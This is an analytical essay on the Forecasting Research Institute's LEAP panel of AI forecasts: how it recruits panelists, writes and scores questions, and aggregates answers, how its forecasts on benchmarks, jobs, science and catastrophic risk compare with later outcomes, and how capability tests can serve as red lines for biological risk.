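|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% |

Elsewhere, Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Many of the additional people were probably recommended by other invitees. The institute had asked invitees to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, which is a sensible way to avoid recruiting only like-minded people. It also moved people between fields according to their current jobs. The final panel had 119 people in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. Of those in industry, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

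The panel includes 60 superforecasters so that the institute can compare their accuracy with the experts' as questions resolve, and learn whether knowledge of AI helps more than general forecasting skill. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency.

The other comparison group is about 1,400 members of the public. The institute recruited them mainly from people who had put a lot of effort into its earlier studies, then weighted their answers to match the American population on characteristics such as age, education and party. People who enjoy forecasting studies may still differ from other Americans. The institute found no consistent difference between the amount of AI progress expected by the better and worse forecasters in this group, but that comparison only covers keen participants.

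### How the institute writes its questions

Each survey has five or six questions, usually on one theme. The second survey, for example, was about AI in science, and the fourth was about whether AI would speed up the development of better AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth survey.

The institute takes ideas for questions from research papers, prediction sites, public statements by AI company leaders, its academic advisory board and the panelists themselves. It adds background information, past data where available, and rules for deciding the answer. Sometimes it uses the answers from one survey to write questions for the next. In the first survey, it asked panelists to describe AI's main cognitive limitations in their own words. In the second, it listed seven limitations from their answers,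 such as hallucination and poor long-term memory, and asked what share of the experts would consider each one serious at the end of 2030.

The institute vets its questions, but Murphy and colleagues had to drop one about AI tutoring in schools because forecasters interpreted it in opposite ways.

Some questions are about a quantity at a certain date, such as the percentage of American ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. Panelists learned that the share was about 0.27%, which the institute had estimated by dividing Waymo's 36,000 daily rides by 13.6 million rides in total. For each year, they gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. They thought the true figure was equally likely to be above or below the median. Someone who gives 5% as the 25th percentile thinks there is a one in four chance that the true figure will be lower.

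For a yes-or-no event, panelists give a probability. For example, the institute asked how likely it was that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, only one of which had been solved by July 2025. If people credit AI with helping, five mathematicians will vote on whether its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

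Another question describes three scenarios for AI's abilities at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take up to five days, and in the rapid scenario, no human freelancer can outperform it. The descriptions also cover areas such as novels, robots and scientific research, so panelists have to choose the scenario that fits best overall.

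LEAP also includes conditional forecasts. In the eighth survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panelists estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, assuming it would arrive before 2100. Murphy and colleagues also planned to ask how employment would grow under slow, moderate and rapid progress. The employment question would be more useful for policy, because two people who disagree about the speed of AI could still agree about its effect on jobs.

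### What participants earn

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90, which works out to about $227 an hour for experts and about $56 for superforecasters.

The institute also offers prizes for well-argued explanations and for accuracy. For probabilities, it measures accuracy with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an expert believes that an event has a 70% chance:

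- If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.
- If she reports 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

A forecaster does best by reporting what she believes. The institute scores forecasts of quantities with a similar rule. For a 25th percentile, the rule penalizes a guess that is too high three times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so a forecaster has a reason to give the value she believes has a 25% chance of being too high.

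This incentive can fail if only the top few forecasters win a prize, because an extreme forecast may then be the best way to win. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave the full prize rules for a later publication. The incentive is also probably weak for questions about 2040, since nobody will know the answers for years.

### From individual answers to a median and a spread

The institute collects each expert's median forecast and reports the median of those. It gives the four fields equal weight, so the many policy experts don't dominate. For the scenario question, it reports averages instead, because the percentages for the three scenarios have to add up to 100.

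The institute measures both how much the experts disagree and how uncertain they are individually. In the third survey, experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, and the median was 18%. As a measure of disagreement, the middle half of the experts gave medians between 9% and 30%. To measure individual uncertainty, the institute took the median of the experts' 25th percentiles, 9%, and of their 75th percentiles, 28%.

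It also combines disagreement and uncertainty in a single distribution. It fits a smooth curve to each expert's three numbers and mixes the curves, as if someone picked an expert at random and then picked an outcome from that expert's curve. The middle half of this mixture runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. Its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

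For work hours, the experts' own uncertainty accounted for 53% of the total uncertainty and disagreement between them for 47%. The split was close to even across all such questions. The far ends of the mixture are less reliable because experts gave no numbers below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, so the result there depends on the shape of the curve.

A median can be badly misleading if the experts fall into two camps. Suppose four of nine experts put the chance of some event at 10%, one at 50% and four at 90%. The median is 50%, so a journalist might report that experts consider the event as likely as not, although only one of them does. If two of the experts who said 90% leave the panel, the median falls to 10% even though no one has changed their estimate.

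Readers would see from the range of the middle half, 10% to 90%, that something was wrong. But the range would be the same if the nine answers were much more evenly spread, such as 5%, 8%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 92% and 95%. Readers need to see all the answers to tell these cases apart. Murphy and colleagues plan to look for clusters of panelists who give similar answers across many questions, which could reveal any lasting camps.

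### When the panel decides the answer

The institute prefers to settle questions with outside data, such as company reports or employment statistics. When outside data aren't available, it can ask panelists for their best estimate of the true figure on the closing date. It has also asked panelists to compare AI's impact by 2040 with that of inventions like the VCR and electricity. It considers that question too subjective to settle, so it offered prizes only for the explanations.

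AGI is also a hard case, because the institute's definition requires AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody could test them all. So the institute asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. This gives forecasters a definite event to predict, but they have to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might give a later date because she thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it. The question also runs to 2100, so it will need a panel that lasts much longer than the planned three years.

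The institute ran into this problem with the scenario question, which asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as the chance of each scenario, but a scenario's chance can differ a lot from the share of panelists expected to choose it. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens, and 25% to choose it even if it doesn't, because she thinks her colleagues are easily impressed. She should predict a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 25% = 38%, almost twice the chance she gives to rapid progress.

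In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the forum writer titotal argued that many respondents had probably misread this long and complicated question. If they did, some answers are probabilities and others are predictions of a vote, and nobody can tell which are which. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but maintained that its main findings were unaffected. It also defended wanting to ask questions it could score. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions to score, which seems better.

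In an online discussion, Connacher Murphy stressed that noisy surveys can still contain useful information. That is a good reason to keep the scenario results, but it doesn't justify reporting them as precise probabilities.

Panelists may also have had the wrong mix of experts in mind. The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people in industry and 35% policy experts. The panel in the paper is about 22% computer scientists, 20% economists and 22% people in industry. This probably made little difference, since experts in different fields mostly gave similar forecasts.

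### Who joined and who left

Experts who agree to make monthly forecasts may think differently about AI from those who decline. In the first survey, 28% of the experts had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those originally invited. Murphy and colleagues defined this group broadly, including anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. Employees of top AI labs made up 18% of the original invitees but only 8% of respondents.

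The institute responded by weighting the answers by several characteristics together, including age, experience and continent. It ended with 16% of the experts from top labs and 12% with ties to effective altruism. The weighting didn't change the experts' forecast on the typical question.

That is reassuring about the characteristics the institute measured, but the lab employees with the boldest expectations may have been too busy to join. Several panelists also skip questions they have inside information about, so the results may lack forecasts from the people who know most about a topic.

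Some experts also drop out between surveys. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first, and another 4% fewer completed the third. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts in the second survey. Only 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys, so the fall from the first to the second should have been no more than 18%, not 23%, unless the 277 includes people who left some questions unanswered.

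The institute hopes that good pay will keep people on the panel, and it promises to monitor whether departures bias the results. It plans to repeat some questions every year, and first did so in the eighth survey. Because it knows who gave each answer, it can compare the same people's answers over time, which would keep it from mistaking a change in membership for a change of opinion.

### Slow answers and shared background

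A few questions closed at the end of 2025, but many run to 2027, 2030 or 2040. The institute hopes to use the early results to identify good forecasters and then look at their long-term forecasts. But among participants in its 2022 tournament, it found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs. If the same is true of LEAP, the best short-term forecasters will be as divided about 2040 as everyone else. Murphy and colleagues reply that LEAP will allow a more precise test, partly because panelists have to answer nearly all the questions, but much of the evidence won't be available until questions resolve in 2027 and 2030.

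The background text may also influence the forecasts. For the question on work hours, panelists read that generative AI assisted 2% of hours, a figure from an early version of a study. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% is nine times the 2% that panelists saw, but only about four times the later midpoint. Anyone who multiplied 2% by an expected growth rate would probably have given a higher forecast if they had started from 4.1%.

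The institute made a similar mistake in a table of manual jobs, giving a total of 4.53 million for 2024 instead of about 4.18 million. The wrong total implied growth of 11% in a year, although the text below the table gave the correct rate of 2.67%.

Averaging forecasts works best when people make different mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone starts from the same wrong number, their errors are more likely to be in the same direction. Murphy and colleagues accept that giving experts the same background information makes their forecasts less independent, but they provide it because experts have little time and many would otherwise have to guess the current figure as well as the future one. The institute has also tested whether the starting values on its interactive charts affect people's answers, and plans to publish the results.

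## What the panel forecast and how the forecasts have fared

LEAP's median expert expects AI to have large effects on work, science and the economy by 2040, but much later than the heads of the leading AI companies have predicted. Most of the questions are still open. In coding, a model has already reached the score the median expert expected for the end of 2030, and the same has very probably happened in mathematics. Most questions about jobs, growth and harm run for years, so it is too early to tell whether those forecasts are also too low. In spring 2026, when LEAP first repeated a question, experts and superforecasters slightly raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact, and the two groups' averages moved closer together.

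### Capabilities

In the first survey, in mid-2025, panelists forecast scores on FrontierMath, a set of problems like those a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days on. The starting point was 19% on Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the benchmark. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. A quarter of the experts expected 60% or less, and 23% expected at least 90%.

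The same survey included the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, which many panelists may have misread. On average, experts gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress. The public gave 26% to rapid progress, one of the few cases in which it expected more than the experts did.

Panelists expected much lower scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

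For the eighth survey, in April and May 2026, the institute used METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that a model completes at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030.

That survey also covered AGI. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because these dates leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall chance of AGI passes 50% only in the late 2050s for someone who holds exactly the experts' median views.

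In the fifth survey, panelists predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters' own score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that this doesn't show enthusiasm, because many who expected an early win thought it would mean little. The human score dates from 2024 and comes from different questions. Many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, which suit a machine. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one could beat the score by luck. If 20 systems each had a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 64%. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but these objections are sound.

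The table compares the median forecasts of the three groups on seven questions.

| Question | Survey | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year a model completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | April–May 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Published February 2026 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | Mid-2025 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
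| Worldwide capacity of the largest class of data centre, end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Year three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | November–December 2025 | 2032 | 2033 | 2031 |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040 | August–September 2025 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | May–June 2026 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

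### Adoption, jobs and growth

The experts expected generative AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, while the public expected 10%. The experts also expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%, though a quarter of them forecast 5% or less for 2030. They expected the share of adults who use AI for companionship every day to rise from 6% to 15% by 2030 and 30% by 2040.

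Experts and superforecasters differed most on self-driving cars. The middle half of the experts forecast that these cars would provide between 10% and 40% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the middle half of the superforecasters forecast between 3% and 25%. Optimists pointed out that Waymo was more than doubling its service every year. The experts' median of 20% would require that pace to continue for six years, since doubling every year from 0.27% at the end of 2024 would give about 17% by the end of 2030. Sceptics replied that each new region needs its own adjustments, down to individual intersections.

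Panelists expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from a 4% fall to a 5% rise, so many expected fewer such jobs. The forecasts don't isolate AI's effect, because a recession or an ageing population would also change the total. To study AI's economic effects directly, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) ran a separate survey that finished in February 2026. Its 560 participants were 401 members of the general public, 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists from the AI industry and AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records.

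People with up to a year of experience made up 15% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies in both 2019 and 2023, but 7% by late 2025. The median expert expected little recovery, with a share of 7.8% in 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10%. Some panelists blamed the decline on AI, and others blamed the wider economy.

The tenth survey, in June and July 2026, asked about economic growth under different speeds of AI progress. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects growth of 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030. An economy growing at 5% a year doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%.

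Experts expected poorer countries to gain less. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median forecast for 2050 was close to 6% even with rapid progress. Some panelists thought robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual way for poorer ones to develop.

The institute also asked how much American chatbot users would want, on average, in return for giving up AI for a month. The median expert forecast about $450 for 2026, and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. Panelists noted that a few heavy users strongly influence such an average. If nine people would accept $50 each and a tenth person would want $4,050, the average is $450.

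### Science and health

Experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of them gave at least 81% and another quarter 30% or less. Many of the optimists relied on a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Pessimists doubted that current models could produce new mathematical ideas, and pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

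Drug discovery was unusual in that superforecasters expected more from AI by 2040 than experts did, and the public expected more than experts in the short run. The public predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 2.5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2027, while experts predicted 1.6%. For 2040, experts predicted a larger share than the public did. Experts probably knew more about how long approval takes. One wrote that a drug typically needs over ten years to win approval, and that no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started the last phase of trials.

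In the tenth survey, experts forecast that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023, would kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. They expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Yet in every scenario they expected people around the world to be about as satisfied with their lives in 2040 as they are now. The average satisfaction score has stayed close to 5.4 out of 10 for over a decade, through a pandemic and high inflation, and the experts saw little reason for AI to change that.

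### Harm

The ninth survey, in May and June 2026, was about risk. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Assuming such an event happens, they gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035, which makes the overall chances about 16% and 31%. Panelists most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

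Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers much larger disasters, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years.

| Median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, though people are poor at judging probabilities as small as 0.08%. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI.

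Some of the difference between the two rows may be due to factors other than faster progress. A world in which AI improves rapidly might also have more investment, weaker regulation or worse relations between governments, and panelists may take these into account in their answers. The institute accepts that its method only partly identifies the added risk.

Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts expected them to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. They gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. They gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

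### Disagreement with company leaders and the public

In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI systems would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. That month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Murphy and colleagues found that most of the panel expected much slower progress. They acknowledge that the two men's claims don't match LEAP's questions exactly, and LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding, but definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

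Some panelists thought the companies' forecasts had already failed. One called Amodei's prediction that AI would soon do 90% of coding "a fantastic dud". That judgement now looks weaker for at least one company, Anthropic, which claims in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. But the figure is Anthropic's own and covers only its own staff, while Amodei's prediction was about coding in the whole country.

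Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on 68 forecasts from the first three surveys for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The public expected less progress than experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%. Superforecasters expected less than experts in 26% of cases and more in 4%, with no detectable difference in the rest.

These percentages exaggerate how far apart the groups are, because even small differences are statistically detectable when over a thousand people answer. A better measure is how often a randomly chosen expert expects more progress than a randomly chosen member of the public. Ignoring ties, this happens about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups didn't differ. Between experts and superforecasters, the figure is about 55%. Differences among economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts were no larger than chance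 would explain, so the large disagreements within the panel don't follow professional lines.

### Forecasts against events

In the table below, only the first row's outcome is certain to beat the forecast. The other rows show readings taken before their questions close.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025 |
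| Longest task completed 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes | 8 May 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 | September 2026 |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | Experts 10% by 2027 | OpenAI has made a claim about one problem | September 2026 |
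| Major government restricts a first public release | Experts 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 | US restricted two models after release | 12 June 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030, public 2033 | Superforecasters still ahead | Early 2026 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro's problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark changes over time and models may do worse on later problems, but the institute says the final answer can't be lower than 33%.

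That set had only 15 problems, so the forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. According to a comment below the institute's post, the four leading models had each solved one problem when the question opened, but had solved three between them. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two more than those models had together. If the 15 problems were a random sample of similar ones, its true success rate could be from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was clearly too low, but the result doesn't reliably show how much the experts underestimated AI's coding ability.

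The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year and came close to the other two forecasts. METR published an estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but didn't consider it robust, so the May figure is the latest firm one.

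The experts' year-end forecast of 3.4 hours will probably turn out too low. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight in about six months and reach the median expert's 2030 forecast by the end of 2026. But a short trend can easily change, and METR may not have enough long tasks to measure the next models well.

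The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. LEAP asked about Tiers 1–3, and Epoch AI had corrected many of the problems since the survey, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But a model that solves nearly all the hardest problems has very probably passed 75% on the easier ones. Several sceptical panelists had cited scores below 10% on Tier 4 as a reason to doubt that AI would soon do serious mathematics.

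The Millennium Prize question is harder to judge. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven prize problems, using a model that The Next Web describes in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Other mathematicians have to check such work, and LEAP's judges would then have to vote on how much AI contributed. If the claim holds up, an event that the median expert gave a 10% chance of happening by 2027 will have happened early, though that alone wouldn't discredit the forecast.

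One event almost met the criteria for the question about governments. On 12 June 2026, two days after the ninth survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't count as restricting a first release because the models were already out. Someone who wanted to know whether governments would intervene at all would reasonably see it as a yes.

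Humans kept their lead over AI at forecasting for longer than some headlines implied. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly comparisons, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, in which professional forecasters beat the AI systems and the gap showed no sign of shrinking. A graph in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* appears to show AI approaching the crowd forecast on the website Metaculus by May 2026, though still well behind the professionals.

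### The record of the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer track record from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had closed. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

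Those questions also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons. Both groups underestimated AI progress, with models doing better than forecast on MATH, on MMLU and on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts. Superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that occurred, and experts assigned 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source.

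The forecasters missed in the same direction on all three tests, and experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did. Both facts count against the forecasters. Low probabilities for the actual results don't necessarily show a mistake on their own, because someone who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges gives only 10% to the correct one.

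LEAP's panelists guessed too low in their coding forecast, even though the institute had published evidence a few months earlier that similar forecasters underestimate benchmark scores. Correcting for this bias is difficult because nobody knows when it will stop, and a forecaster who adds a large allowance for surprise will guess too high in the year that progress slows down.

### Benchmark scores and real-world impact

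After GPT-5.2's result, the institute wrote that the median expert was "substantially underestimating the progress of development" of leading systems. It didn't extend this conclusion about capabilities to the same survey's forecasts about hiring, company values and data centres. Murphy and colleagues maintain that the combined forecasts remain informative despite past errors, and point out that predictions about fusion power have repeatedly been too optimistic.

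This caution makes sense, because a forecast of impact combines a view about what models will be able to do with a view about what effect those abilities will have. A high benchmark score is evidence against a low forecast of ability. It may even suggest that the forecaster overestimated the effect of a given level of ability. Suppose an economist expects models to score 30% on some test next year and output to grow by an extra 0.3% as a result. If models score 60% and output grows by the same extra 0.3%, her forecast of output was right, and she should conclude that each point on the test adds half as much to growth as she thought.

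LEAP's conditional forecasts give some idea of how much a surprise about capabilities ought to matter. Take the experts' figures for cybercrime losses in 2031, $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress, and suppose for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities. A person who gives rapid progress a 25% chance expects:

0.25 × $70 billion + 0.75 × $46 billion = $52 billion

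If new test scores lead her to double that chance to 50%, her estimate rises by only 12%, to $58 billion. The same change would lower her estimate of deaths from disease in 2050 by 21%, from about 1.36 million to 1.08 million. Her estimates change by much less than the odds of rapid progress because much of the impact would happen anyway or depends on other things.

Some panelists expected little impact because they thought the technology would stall without a new kind of model, and the recent scores count against that view. Others expected little because of obstacles outside the technology. One compared the economy to shipping, where more traffic makes a narrow canal more costly. Another wrote that every job looks easy to people who don't do it. High scores on coding problems don't address these objections, and the study of GitHub programmers found a similar bottleneck between writing code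 and releasing software.

A benchmark question can close as soon as a company releases a better model, while employment in 2030 or drug sales in 2040 takes years to observe. LEAP's early record therefore consists mostly of the kind of question on which forecasters were already known to guess low. METR (2025) worked with the institute to ask 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how several hypothetical levels of AI progress would affect society. The study was motivated by the fact that people who accept a measurement of AI's ability to automate AI research still disagree about whether that automation would transform the economy.

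Still, the benchmark results should change the impact forecasts somewhat. Panelists who thought rapid progress was unlikely, but expected much larger effects if it happened, have good reason to raise their estimates. How much they should raise them depends on how serious they think the obstacles are, a question that test scores haven't settled.

### How the forecasts moved

In spring 2026, LEAP again asked its panelists how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist divided 100% probability among the levels, and the institute calculated that person's expected level. For example, someone who gives 50% to level 7 and 50%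 to level 9 has an expected level of 8.

For people who answered both surveys, the averages were:

| Group | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters, the two groups who follow AI most closely, fell from 0.36 to 0.17, mainly because superforecasters moved towards the experts. Both groups moved away from the public, and the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled from 0.32 to 0.64.

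Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026, when 43% chose it.

It isn't clear that participants who disagreed moved closer together. If two people at levels 7 and 9 both move up by 0.2, the average rises but they disagree as much as before. Of the participants who answered both surveys, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one and 11% fell by more than one. Nearly as many people made a large move down as up, which suggests that some of the movement was noise, since a person may fill in six percentages differently nine months later without having changed her mind.

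*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of view from noise. Two surveys aren't enough to do this, but a third would show whether the people whose forecasts rose in 2026 kept them there or moved back.

Superforecasters also expected more from AI than experts did on several of the newer questions. In the first three surveys, when the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less. By spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks two years sooner than experts did and AGI to arrive three years sooner, and they thought a major AI-driven accident or attack was more likely. The questions were different, so this doesn't prove they changed their minds, but it is consistent with the rise in their estimates of AI's impact. They may have learned from the tournament,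 where their AI forecasts had been less accurate than the experts'.

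## Forecasts tied to tests of dangerous capabilities

LEAP's panelists estimated AI's harms under slow or rapid progress, but a policymaker can't easily tell which is happening. A test of one ability gives a clearer signal, and Open Philanthropy paid the Forecasting Research Institute for two projects that combined forecasts with such tests. In the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, which those grants may have funded, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an LLM matched a top team of virologists on a specific test. Most participants expected an LLM to match the team after 2030. One did so within months, yet a later group of forecasters still put the risk at 0.3%. In a randomized trial published in 2026, novices with LLMs completed the main laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them.

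### From a worry to a red line

People have to be able to agree on when a model has crossed a red line. Two people could know everything about a model and still disagree about whether it "helps terrorists make weapons". To operationalize the line, researchers turn the worry into questions with definite answers:

1. They name a harm, with a minimum size and a date, such as an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.
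2. They choose a test result that would signal the harm, and specify the test, the score and the deadline.
3. They ask experts how likely the harm is if a model gets that result, and how likely it is otherwise.
4. They ask how far certain safeguards would lower the risk.

Choosing the test is probably the hardest part. If it is too easy, harmless models will pass it and people will learn to ignore the result. If it is too hard, a model may become dangerous long before it passes. The experts' answers at the third step are a partial check on the choice of test. If the experts would give the same probability of harm whatever the result, the test is of little use as a warning.

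A single threshold also doesn't measure progress below it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes using a series of tasks of increasing difficulty instead. Experts might estimate, for example, how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop a type of malware if a certain coding task were the hardest that its LLM could solve more than nine times out of ten. Researchers then repeat the question for easier and harder tasks, so a moderate improvement in a model leads to a moderate change in the estimate.

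### What the two grants paid for

Open Philanthropy's $125,000 red-line grant and its $358,850 tripwire grant of October 2024 both paid for defining tests of dangerous capabilities and forecasting their results. No publication seems to credit either grant.

The Forecasting Research Institute's biological-risk study is the obvious candidate for work funded by the two grants. The institute defined thirteen possible LLM capabilities and collected forecasts about them, which is very close to the stated purpose of both grants. It surveyed the participants between December 2024 and February 2025, soon after the second award. But neither the memo that summarizes the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, nor the institute's post about it, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, names a funder. The institute has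 other donors, so it is plausible but unproven that the grants paid for the study.

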